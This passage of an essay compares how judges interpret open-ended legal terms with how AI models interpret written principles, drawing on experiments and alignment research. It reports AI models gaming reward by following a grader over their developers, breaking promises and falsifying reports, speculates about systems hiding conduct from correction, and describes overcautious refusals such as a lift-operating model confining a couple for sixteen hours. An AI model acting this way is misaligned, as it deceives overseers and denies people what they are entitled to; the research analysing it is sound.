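A second experiment is much less encouraging. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. The statute of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia makes it a crime to aid and abet war crimes, but does not define aiding and abetting. The defendant was a general who had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an army in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians. Both sides agreed that he must go free if the law required help "specifically directed" to the crimes, so the judges only had to decide whether it did.

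Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* reproduces the papers the judges read. Some judges received the case of Borislav Vuković, a Serb who later became chairman of the United Serbia party. Others received the case of Ante Horvat, a Croat who later helped lead a reconciliation commission and whose brief expressed "deep regret" at the bloodshed. These differences have no bearing on what aiding and abetting means. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the precedent. One earlier decision had rejected the requirement of specific direction after a long discussion, and the other had mentioned it in passing as part of the definition.

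The precedent had no detectable effect. Judges upheld one man's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's, a difference of about seven votes if sixteen judges heard each case. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendants' characters.

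Some of these findings are less damning than they sound. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, so a judge could reasonably have declined to follow it. The two defendants differed in nationality, politics and remorse, so we cannot tell which of these mattered. In one version of its brief, the prosecution also mistakenly wrote that the precedent "required" specific direction, when it should have written "rejected", though it then quoted the court rejecting it. The researchers concluded from the judges' written reasons that the error had misled nobody. They are probably right, since the quotation was clear, but their main finding is a reason not to rely too heavily on judges' written reasons.

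Later experiments have supported part of the result. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to 299 judges in seven countries. Outside the United States, some judges received a far stronger precedent, a disguised version of the tribunal's actual decision on the same facts. Over the whole sample, precedent still had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than that of the defendant's personal attributes.

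Judges in the American experiment wrote about a precedent that had no visible influence on them, but precedent did appear to influence the Chinese judges. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, report that 60 per cent of those who received the strongest precedent reversed the conviction, as it implied they should, compared with 14 and 18 per cent of those who received the other two. Many followed a precedent without mentioning it. Only 29 per cent of the participants mentioned theirs, and China's highest court forbids judges to cite ordinary precedents as the basis for a judgment.

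The effect of sympathy did not reappear when federal judges decided a more familiar kind of case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 judges a car accident case and varied the law, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected decisions, or that rules constrained judges more than standards. With 61 judges spread over eight versions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the finding holds up, though, a drafter who replaces a pointer with a direct specification may gain less control than Kaplow's account suggests. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, call the effect of law in the few direct experiments "puzzlingly weak". Judges in a laboratory do not have to worry about being reversed on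 appeal, which may partly explain the weak effect.

### Judges and students

The war crimes appeal also allows a direct comparison of experienced interpreters and beginners. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the case to 91 students from elite American law schools. The students followed the law and ignored the defendant's character, the opposite of what the judges had done. GPT-4o behaved like the students when Posner and Saran (2025) gave it the same case in *Judge AI*. In Kahan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the students were more biased than the judges.

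Federal judges presumably understand a precedent at least as well as students do. They may have recognised that this one was weak, which would explain why they set it aside but not why they treated the two generals differently. More likely, judges and students wanted different things. Students earn marks by applying the authorities in front of them, while a judge with decades of experience may feel entitled to reach what looks like a just result. If so, the premise about motive failed for the judges, and more legal skill would not have changed that.

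The two experiments also tested for different kinds of bias. Kahan and colleagues checked whether judges with opposing values moved in opposite directions. If every judge had disliked Vuković equally, they would have agreed with one another and passed that test. Spamann and Klöhn measured this kind of shared reaction. Kahan and colleagues suggest that judges who favour a sympathetic party may be showing a common professional sensibility. That could be true, but the drafters of a statute may not have shared that sensibility.

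### Do many judges together do better than one?

It may be better to test courts collectively than to test a single judge, because hundreds of courts interpret open-ended terms over decades and their individual errors might cancel out. Economists have proposed several ways in which judge-made law could improve without any judge trying to improve it.

In 1977 George Priest, who later taught on Manne's course for judges, argued that inefficient rules weed themselves out. A bad rule causes more expensive disputes, so people take it to court more often, and each lawsuit gives a judge a chance to change it. Suppose that each state has either a good or a bad rule about ladders. Its courts hear a challenge to the bad rule in 30 per cent of years and to the good rule in 10 per cent, and the judges choose between the rules by tossing a coin. A state with the bad rule then has a 15 per cent chance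 each year of switching to the good one, and a state with the good rule has a 5 per cent chance of switching back. In the long run, the share of states with the good rule, g, satisfies

0.05 × g = 0.15 × (1 − g),

so g = 0.75. If the judges prefer the bad rule and choose it 60 per cent of the time, the chances of switching become 12 and 6 per cent, and two-thirds of the states still end up with the good rule.

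Paul Rubin, writing the same year, looked at who has a reason to keep suing. If both sides expect many similar disputes, an inefficient rule costs one side more than it saves the other, so the side it hurts has the stronger reason to keep challenging it. If only one side expects many such disputes, like the insurer that chose which ladder cases to appeal, the rule gradually shifts in that side's favour, whether or not it is efficient.

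Neither process favours what a drafter meant, so convergence on efficiency matches the drafters' aim only if they wanted efficiency. Lawsuits are driven by costs and would push a ladder statute towards the cheapest overall result, even if the legislature had wanted to protect workers at a higher price.

Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer published a more cautious model in 2007. Their judges are biased and cannot discard a precedent, but they can *distinguish* it by holding that some new fact takes a case outside the old rule. Suppose the first court holds that it is always careless to leave a ladder untied. A judge who favours employers makes an exception for dry, level ground, and a later judge who favours workers limits the exception to short ladders. Each wanted to help one side, but the rule now depends on the ground and the ladder's height, which both affect the danger. Gennaioli and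 Shleifer conclude that the law improves on average, because opposing biases partly cancel and the rule becomes more precise, but that it becomes fully efficient only under special conditions. The improvement also requires judges with different biases, since if all of them favour employers, every new exception will too.

Shleifer then helped to test whether real courts converge. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) tracks the *economic loss rule* through 461 appeal decisions by state courts in construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. Roughly, under this rule, someone who has lost only money must rely on a contract and cannot sue in tort. If a badly built roof falls on a visitor, the visitor can sue the builder in tort. But if the roof only leaks, the owner needs a contract with the builder, which someone who bought the house second-hand may not have.

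Over the 35 years the law did not settle, and it developed differently in different states. Niblett and colleagues found that plaintiffs' claims, the relative economic power of the parties and federal decisions that did not bind the state courts all influenced its development. Richard Posner, one of those colleagues, had long argued that judge-made law tends towards efficiency, so he had no reason to hope for this result. Farnsworth writes in *The Economic Loss Rule* that courts gave the rule such different boundaries that lawyers came to regard it with "puzzlement and dread". The American Law Institute eventually returned to drafting and set out to define the rule in a restatement.

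This evidence covers one rule in one kind of dispute, and 35 years may be too short. Priest's theory also allows for some instability. In the ladder example, individual states keep switching forever, although most have the good rule at any time. But a drafter who relies on courts to correct one another's errors needs them to do so within a useful period, and a generation of appeal judges did not do so here.

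### Facts, reasoning and aims

A "more capable" interpreter might know more facts, reason better from the same facts, or merely look more capable because its aims are closer to the drafters'. Legal history offers the most evidence about the effect of new facts. Judge Hand knew what a radio cost in 1932, and the Reichsgericht knew in 1923 that the mark had collapsed. Later judges nearly always know facts the drafters didn't, which often makes their readings easier to defend. But they also lack some knowledge the drafters had. Justice Gorsuch needed old dictionaries to establish what "contracts of employment" meant in 1925, when any member of Congress would have known.

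Interpreters' aims can change while their knowledge and ability stay the same. Most German judges who served after 1933 had also served before then, with the same training and the same legal code.

Better reasoning is the advantage that matters most to the hopeful argument, but law provides the least evidence about it. No court has ever been much more intelligent than the legislature whose laws it interpreted. The justices who decided *Leegin* had more economics to draw on than those who decided *Dr. Miles*, but nobody has shown that they reasoned better, and they still disagreed after reading the same briefs.

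Comparisons between people alive at the same time are the nearest substitute, but those people differ in several ways at once. A lawyer differs from a member of the public in knowledge, practice, and beliefs about what a judge is supposed to do. The specialist patent court raises the same difficulty, since its judges may have understood patents better than their predecessors did or may only have favored patents more.

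## How do AI models interpret open-ended principles?

AI models are easier to experiment on than courts. Researchers can give one model the same case a hundred times, change a single phrase, or substitute another model while keeping everything else the same. The results already matter to developers because AI models now do much of the interpreting when a company trains a new model on written principles.

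### How a reading becomes part of training

The best-known method is *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two stages. In the first, a model that follows almost any instruction answers a harmful request. A copy of the model criticises the answer in light of a principle picked at random from a written list, the "constitution", and the first model revises it. After several rounds, the developers train a model on the revised answers. In the second stage, this model writes pairs of answers, and a judging model picks the one that better fits a random principle. The developers then use those choices in further training.

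Suppose the principle is "minimise harm", and a user wants an honest opinion of his first novel, which is bad. A judging model that counts hurt feelings as harm will choose a kinder answer, while one that counts only physical harm may choose a franker one. The model being trained learns whichever interpretation the judging model happened to use. Nobody publishes reasons for that choice or has a way to appeal it.

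Broad readings of harm can have strange results. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The model had been told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, it shut the doors and kept them in the lift. It still refused to let them out sixteen hours later, when one of them was crying.

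### Five judges and one principle

He and colleagues measured how much the interpretation of a principle depends on which model interprets it. They used 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023, and 5,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot. Five open models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.3, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3) judged whether the chatbot's answers complied with the principles. The models applied all 56 principles to 1,000 of the conversations, and the five principles that produced the most disagreement to all 5,000.

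The study measures disagreement by *entropy*. If a share p of the judges say that an answer complies, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the judges split evenly.

| Verdicts of five judges | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.97 |

For 20 of the 56 principles, the judges disagreed in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those they disagreed in over 85 per cent. One of the two required an answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination, and the other required it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit. The judges disagreed on the equality principle in 94 per cent of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81, which implies that three-to-two splits were about as common as four-to-one splits. They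 disagreed on the principle about torture and cruelty in only 24 per cent.

These figures probably overstate the problem for training. Anthropic's original principles are for choosing which of two answers fits better, but He and colleagues turned them into commands that a single answer either meets or fails. Judges could easily disagree about whether a soup recipe "clearly recognizes" a right to equality. One might fail the recipe for not mentioning equality, and another might pass it because it denies nobody's rights. A judging model that had to choose between two recipes would have a different and probably easier task.

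When He and colleagues told a single model, Qwen2.5, to read the equality principle by various legal methods, its verdicts hardly changed, and the entropy never rose above 0.03. Switching models affected the verdicts on this principle far more than changing the method did. Rüthers found a similar pattern among German judges under the Nazis.

### Telling the judges how to read

He and colleagues next gave all five judges the same method of interpretation. They adapted twelve methods from a legal handbook by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. Under "narrow", the judges were to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, and under "broad", they were to serve the principle's purpose. Under "negative implication", they were to treat anything missing from a list as excluded.

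| Principle | Entropy with no method | With the most helpful method | With the least helpful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

A shared method of interpretation usually increased agreement, but even the best method left a good deal of disagreement, and none was best for every principle. For example, negative implication produced the most agreement about equality and the least about assumptions. With no method, all five models favored broad readings on average, though most read the instruction to be "ethical and moral" narrowly.

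A developer could choose whichever method produces the most agreement on each principle, but that method may not be the one the drafters assumed.

### Rewriting the principle

Another way to reduce disagreement is to reword the principles, as an agency does when it turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. He and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite five principles. They rewarded it when Qwen2.5 reached the same verdict under all twelve methods, and also for staying close to the original text.

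Agreement rose sharply after the rewording. The entropy of "minimize long-term risks for humanity" fell from 0.34 to 0.02 when the model replaced "minimize" with "prioritize actions that reduce." Another principle had required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, and its entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03 when the new version required only that they not "promote or condone" it. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. However, the new torture principle is less demanding, since a neutral description of a medieval dungeon satisfies it but arguably not the old one.

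A simpler technique, which only prompted a model to write clearer rules, replaced the principle about long-term risks with a requirement that every answer include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, but a song has almost nothing to do with what the drafters wanted. The people who checked the revision rejected it.

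Low entropy means only that the judges give the same verdict, and they may all be passing or failing nearly every answer. He et al. acknowledge that their rewriting method improves consistency but does not guarantee that a principle keeps its author's intent.

### Does a longer text help?

OpenAI's *model specification* is much more detailed than a list of 56 sentences and includes worked examples. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested how models behave when the principles in such a document conflict. The researchers, from Anthropic, Thinking Machines and other organisations, generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph, without caveats, assuring his board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

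Twelve models, including Claude 4 Opus, GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, gave substantially different answers to more than 70,000 requests. Much of this is unsurprising, because the companies train their models towards different aims. A better test of interpretation had three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models against OpenAI's specification. Claude found a problem with 48 per cent of the answers, and the other two with about 36 per cent each. Pairs of judges agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent of the answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three together scored 0.42.

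In one case, an OpenAI model wrote a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as a parent had requested. o3 rated the response as compliant with the specification because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it as a violation of the factual accuracy requirement because it left out two well-established theories. Zhang and colleagues checked such disputes and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the specification and few from oversight. They deliberately looked for hard requests, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

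Models can also agree with one another and still depart from the text. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach, because the specification tells models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. In one of the specification's examples, the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. That example shows how the drafters expected the specification to apply, and it supports writing the essay. But the drafters also asked for accuracy, and might answer that a business plan need not contain falsehoods. Unlike the Congress of 1890, they can still clarify what they meant.

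### Models as formalist judges

GPT-4o decided the mock war crimes appeal as the law students did. Posner and Saran then tried several ways of prompting it to decide more like the human judges, and none worked. They call GPT-4o a "formalist" judge, one who applies the legal materials and disregards everything else.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the car accident case that 61 federal judges had already decided. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 applied the law correctly every time, whether the law was a rule or a standard. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes. Posner doubts that this makes the model a better judge. In an April 2026 lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students are formalists too, and asked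 whether anyone would want them on the bench. He also said that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges.

A drafter may instead see a judge who ignores the parties' charm as faithful, but the legal materials in those experiments pointed to an answer. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes what happened when the law left the decision open. Five models advised someone who could break a contract, compensate the other side in full and still come out ahead. For example, a roofer might drop a job, pay the customer 1,000 for the inconvenience and take another job that pays 3,000 more. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 4 per cent. Contract law determines the compensation owed for breaking a contract, but not whether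 a person ought to break it. GPT-5's perfect record on the car accident therefore does not indicate what it would advise the roofer.

### What do models consider reasonable?

In 2024, *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* described models as falling short of people's shared understanding of reasonable behaviour. Later results are more favourable. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments on lay judgment with language models in place of human participants. A 2026 revision covers nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. When judging carelessness, the models gave more weight to what other people do than to costs and benefits, as the human participants had in Jaeger's study. However, some of the models' training data may have included the original studies, so a match with published results is weaker evidence than a match with new ones.

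For *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (September 2026), Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco put 25 questions to 500 people and 26 models from six companies. The questions included Tobia's thirteen about reasonable quantities. About half of the people gave reasonable amounts, and the rest gave ideal ones. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the people's, but on 23 of the 25 questions the two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain. On some questions, the median answers of the people and the models were far apart.

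| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes for a traffic stop | 12 | 15 |
| Days of detention before deportation | 10 | 90 |
| Percentage of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety | 15 | 5 |
| Months an employer can stop a former worker joining a competitor | 6 | 12 |

Patel and colleagues suggest that the models favour governments and companies, but recall of legal rules may explain some of the gap. American law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and the models may have recalled that rule instead of making the judgment the question asked for. Nearly all of them also gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord, while people's answers varied. The researchers had told the models to reply with a number and no reasoning, which may have encouraged such answers.

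The uniformity of the models' answers could matter more than the direction in which they lean. Twelve jurors who disagree about a carmaker's duties have to argue about them, but if twelve copies of a model all answer "5 per cent", there is no disagreement to resolve. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. If a developer used such models to decide what "reasonable" requires, the standard would move towards those groups' views without anyone having chosen that.

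In 2026 Alex Mark tested whether AI models apply the duty of reasonable care without being reminded of it. Mark asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 about five everyday plans, such as mending a friend's leaking roof by hammering new shingles over the old ones. Each model responded 100 times when asked simply for its opinion, and 100 times when asked to consider only the law of negligence. Mark scored the responses from 1 (advises against the plan) to 5 (approves it).

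Mentioning negligence lowered the average score by about 0.6 points. The largest change came when a user planned to throw bags of broken glass into a dumpster. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.0 on the plain request, overlooking the danger to garbage collectors, and 1.0 when asked to consider negligence. It could evidently work out what the duty required, but didn't do so until asked. Grok 4 approved of the roof repair in both versions, with scores of 4.0 and 3.8, although Mark considered the plan clearly careless. That looks more like a mistake about the standard. The test is small and covers advice, not actions, and Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the scoring under Mark's guidance.

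### Recovering what the drafters wrote

Most of these studies compare models with one another or with people who did not draft the text. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that language models are not yet fit to interpret legal texts for judges. They also argue that no experiment can show a model's reading to be correct, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

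Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, avoided this problem for contracts. They took real agreements, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to infer it from the rest. In one agreement, a rapper's booking agency was entitled to its commission even if a show did not take place, unless the agency's gross negligence was to blame. The readers saw the contract without that clause, learned that the artist had been injured before a concert, and chose among four answers about the commission. Another clause gave careful readers some help, because under it a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to be paid.

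Ordinary people recovered the hidden terms about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Law students did slightly better, and experienced lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time. The language models were right 88 per cent of the time and also did well on over 100 other contracts. Arbel and Hoffman took the original contracts from court files behind a paywall, so the models are less likely to have memorised them. When the researchers rewrote parts of a contract, the models' predictions shifted in the direction the new wording implied.

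This is the best evidence so far that a more capable reader can be more faithful to the drafters, at least when faithfulness is measured only by what they actually decided. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and only a third from the language of the particular contract. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. They still beat every group of people on the unusual terms, but at that error rate a drafter who wants such a term has good reason to write it down.

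Arbel and Hoffman hid only terms that the parties had agreed on, so their test provides little evidence about terms that drafters left open because they disagreed, or terms they did not want a court to fill. It also does not cover questions that are openly about values, such as how much a carmaker should spend on safety.

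## How far does the legal evidence carry over to AI?

Courts have interpreted "good faith" and "restraint of trade" for over a century. Language models beat experienced lawyers at recovering hidden contract terms, but nobody has watched an AI system interpret one goal for decades. Using the courts' record to forecast how AI systems will interpret open-ended goals requires three assumptions. The first is that the known cases are a fair sample of how courts treat open-ended terms. The second is that whatever kept judges close to the drafters' aims, or drew them away, affects AI systems in much the same way. The third is that this remains true when a system is far more capable than the people who wrote its goal.

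### Which disputes reach a court

Suppose a worker falls from a roofer's untied ladder and wants 100,000 in damages. If both of them can see who would win in court, they will probably settle and save the lawyers' fees. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, built a model on this idea. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain that it places every dispute on a line according to how careless the defendant was, with the legal standard as a point on that line. Both sides know where the standard is, but each makes some error in judging what the defendant did. They go to trial if

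P₁ − P₂ > (C − S) / J,

where P₁ and P₂ are the worker's and the roofer's estimates of the chance that the worker will win, C and S are what a trial and a settlement would cost the two of them together, and J is the award. If a trial costs 20,000 more than a settlement, they go to trial only when their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points.

Suppose the roofer judges his own conduct more favourably than the worker does, by one standard deviation of the usual error. If the worker places the case exactly at the legal standard, she puts her chance of winning at 50 per cent and he puts it at 16 per cent, a gap of 34 points, so they go to trial. If she places the case two standard deviations on his side of the standard, she puts her chance at 2 per cent and he puts it at 0.1 per cent, so they settle. The same disagreement about what happened can therefore lead to a trial in a close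 case but has little effect in a clear one.

Someone who reads only decided cases will therefore think "reasonable care" is less settled than it is. Reading only appeals narrows the sample further, and *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, a comparison of published and unpublished job discrimination cases, raises the same worry about the trial rulings that courts choose to publish. This is mildly good news for a developer, because an open-ended term may work well in thousands of disputes that leave no public record. But settlements don't show that courts interpret the term as the legislature would have. Once every lawyer knows that courts consider it unreasonable to leave a ladder untied, those cases settle too, whether or not the legislature would have agreed.

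Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs will win about half of trials wherever the legal standard is set, if both sides judge cases very accurately and have equal amounts at stake. The few disputes that reach trial will then lie close to the standard, on either side of it. Courts could therefore double the care they require without any lasting change in how often plaintiffs win. Klerman and Lee think this prediction goes too far. Priest and Klein assumed that about 99 per cent of American cases settle, because only 1 per cent reached trial, but judges end many cases without a trial. A better estimate of the settlement rate is two-thirds, and in many other countries the rate is 20 per cent or less. When fewer cases settle, win rates do carry some information about the law. In the patent cases after 1982, for example, courts kept upholding well over half of the patents for two decades.

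The few studies that cover settled disputes mostly confirm that disputes that reach trial are atypical, though not always because they are close. Experts who reviewed medical malpractice files found that 10 per cent of the claims involving a real error went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of the others. A doctor often knows better than the patient whether there was a mistake, so careless doctors may settle while careful ones fight. Courts would then see too many weak claims, not too many close ones. A New York study, however, found that settlements and trials were worth almost the same on average. Tests of AI models on ordinary conversations have no such filter, so we should not compare the disagreement they measure among models directly with disagreement among courts.

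Evidence from whole legal systems is also subject to survivorship bias. The courts that lawyers study most are largely in countries where people tolerated the courts' interpretations for a long time. There is usually less to read where judges strayed so far that people stopped using the courts or a new regime removed them. This makes open-ended terms look safer than they are, though nobody can say by how much, because legal systems also collapse through invasion or bankruptcy. The failure of German law after 1933 is very well documented, but partly because later German lawyers could study it freely. People in a society that had handed control to an unfaithful AI system might not have that freedom.

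### Judges and AI systems

Judges share a language and upbringing with legislators, so the legal record is too encouraging as evidence about a system without that background, like Wentworth's AI that tried to keep genocides out of the news. Language models have narrowed the gap in understanding, since they learn from more statutes, novels and complaints than any judge could read. But upbringing also gives most judges some wish to be fair, which a system can lack even if it understands fairness.

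Courts also divide the work of interpretation among many people. If each of 1,000 judges independently has a 5 per cent chance of misreading a new statute, about 50 will get it wrong, and an appeal court can compare their rulings with the other 950. If 1,000 copies of one model do the job and all read the statute the same way, there is a 5 per cent chance that every copy gets it wrong. The expected number of errors is the same, but if the copies are wrong, the appeal court has no correct ruling to compare theirs with. Real judges share some errors too, so the difference is smaller than these figures suggest.

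Courts work slowly, which is a safeguard that AI systems lack. A new reading of "reasonable care" spreads one case at a time, and insurers, legislators and other judges can object before it is widely adopted. A model can apply a new reading to millions of requests in a day.

A developer can replace an interpreter more easily than a government can. A government that wants different judges often has to wait for vacancies, while a developer can withdraw a faulty model everywhere at once. Anyone who took control of the developer would have the same power. The Nazi regime had to win over or frighten a whole profession, and some courts still resisted in 1936, whereas a regime that controlled a widely used model would only have to retrain it.

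Unlike a judge, who rules on what other people did, an AI agent interprets the goal it is acting on. It resembles Menlove, who wanted his own best judgment to decide whether his haystack was safe. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points to a closer comparison in the law of agency, which requires people acting on someone else's behalf to stay within the authority they were given and sometimes to ask what an instruction means. Agency law works partly because a court can later disagree with the agent, so it offers little reassurance about agents who never face a court.

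The legal evidence also makes open-ended goals for AI look safer than they are, because a judge's mistakes are easier to correct. Higher courts can reverse a judge, often before anyone has acted on the ruling. Developers can undo a model's training, but they may be unable to undo what the model has already done, such as deleting a client's records. A judge who expects a reversal cannot stop the higher court from hearing the appeal, whereas a capable AI system that expected correction might hide its conduct, or behave well only until the risk of correction had passed.

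An AI system might change the values it is supposed to estimate. Courts do this when people get used to their rulings, but few people ever speak to a judge, whereas more than a billion use AI. For example, people might think a landlord should give 30 hours' notice before entering a flat, while a model that estimates their opinion almost correctly always recommends one hour less. If people move a fifth of the way towards its advice each year, and the developer retrains the model on their new opinion, then after fifty years they will think 20 hours is enough. A developer who checked the model against public opinion in any of those years would find an error of only one hour.

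### What the interpreter is rewarded for

Life tenure protects American federal judges from punishment for their rulings. Developers treat a model in almost the opposite way, training it with rewards based on scores from a *grader*, which is usually an automated process. The model may learn to do either what its developers intended or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, watching the model doesn't reveal which it has learned.

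*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to separate them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a training run that included no safety training, then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of computer code and a rival authority preferred another, while a second copy learned the reverse. If each copy wrote in the style it had learned the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the rival's. The documents had to include a rival because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users shared it.

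The grader's rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law on clear code, which was included as a deliberately weak comparison. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of the model favoured the grader more strongly over all three. How the model weighed those three against one another changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority. Code style is trivial and the law was fictional, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a model will obey a law because it knows what the law requires.

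Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
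|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the late version usually did what it believed the grader rewarded, against the wishes of the company's leadership. The early version's behavior depended much less on that belief. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model could falsify regulatory reports.

These results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and safety training might have changed them. Training on invented documents could also have altered the models in unintended ways. OpenAI's model specification was not among the rivals, and Højmark and colleagues accept that it might influence a model more than the grader does. Even so, the trend is a problem for the forecast from courts, because later versions departed further from the developers' wishes when these differed from the grader's,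 and those versions had received more training, which normally makes a model more capable.

The nearest legal parallel to a model trained by reward is a judge who reads "good faith" as the government wants because the government controls promotions. A constitution can protect judges from that pressure by separating their careers from their rulings. Training by reward allows no such separation, because the score shapes the model. Developers can try to make the grader reward the right things, but a grader that scores answers for fairness also has to interpret "fair".

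### Using law to guide AI

Legal scholars and computer scientists who work on *legal alignment* mostly want to use law for a different purpose, to build AI systems, and their case does not require courts to have been especially faithful to drafters. Kolt and colleagues describe three ways to do this. A system could obey existing laws, as a human in its place would have to. It could use lawyers' methods to interpret vague principles in its instructions. Or developers could copy legal structures, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty, when they design the relationship between a system and its users. The main attraction is legitimacy, since democratic legislatures make laws in public, while companies write most of the principles for today's models themselves.

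In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) proposes that models learn from legal standards in particular, because people already use them to apply shared expectations to unforeseen situations. The proposal treats law as information about what people want and does not rely on the threat of punishment. Surveys and collections of moral judgments also contain such information, but Nay objects that they lack an authoritative way to combine conflicting views. This is a good argument for using law to teach models what people want, but it does not establish whether a model that has learned this will act on it.

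Cullen O'Keefe addresses conduct more directly with the idea of a "law-following AI", a system designed to comply rigorously with a defined set of human-made rules, using legal methods of interpretation. In 2025 O'Keefe and several co-authors considered the possibility of giving AI systems themselves legal duties. Kolt and colleagues explain that this would require changing the law and might mean treating the systems as legal actors, somewhat as the law treats companies. Citing the same work, they describe one advantage, which is that a system's target would update whenever the law changed. This dynamic reference carries the same risk as the one through which the International Finance Corporation lost its absolute immunity.

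Caputo draws the closest parallel between judges and models. Precedent guides a judge, and training data guides a model, by supplying patterns from the past. When several answers fit those patterns, both need values or principles to choose among them. The parallel describes well how judges and models reach answers, but precedent also binds a judge who dislikes it, while training data only makes some answers more likely.

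Kolt and colleagues see grounds for optimism that legal methods could work even for systems more capable than people, partly because law already governs multinational companies and large bureaucracies, though they call this a hopeful prediction. A company can do more than any one person, but it consists of people who live in the same world as legislators, sometimes leak documents and do not want to go to prison. Law's record with companies is therefore weak evidence about an AI system with no such people inside it.

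### Objections to law as a target

The law requires too little of people to be a complete guide to good behavior. For example, it is usually legal to lie to a friend about why you missed her wedding. Kolt and colleagues accept this and call legal alignment a "lower bound". Nay agrees that ethics must guide an AI system where the law is prejudiced or doesn't address a question.

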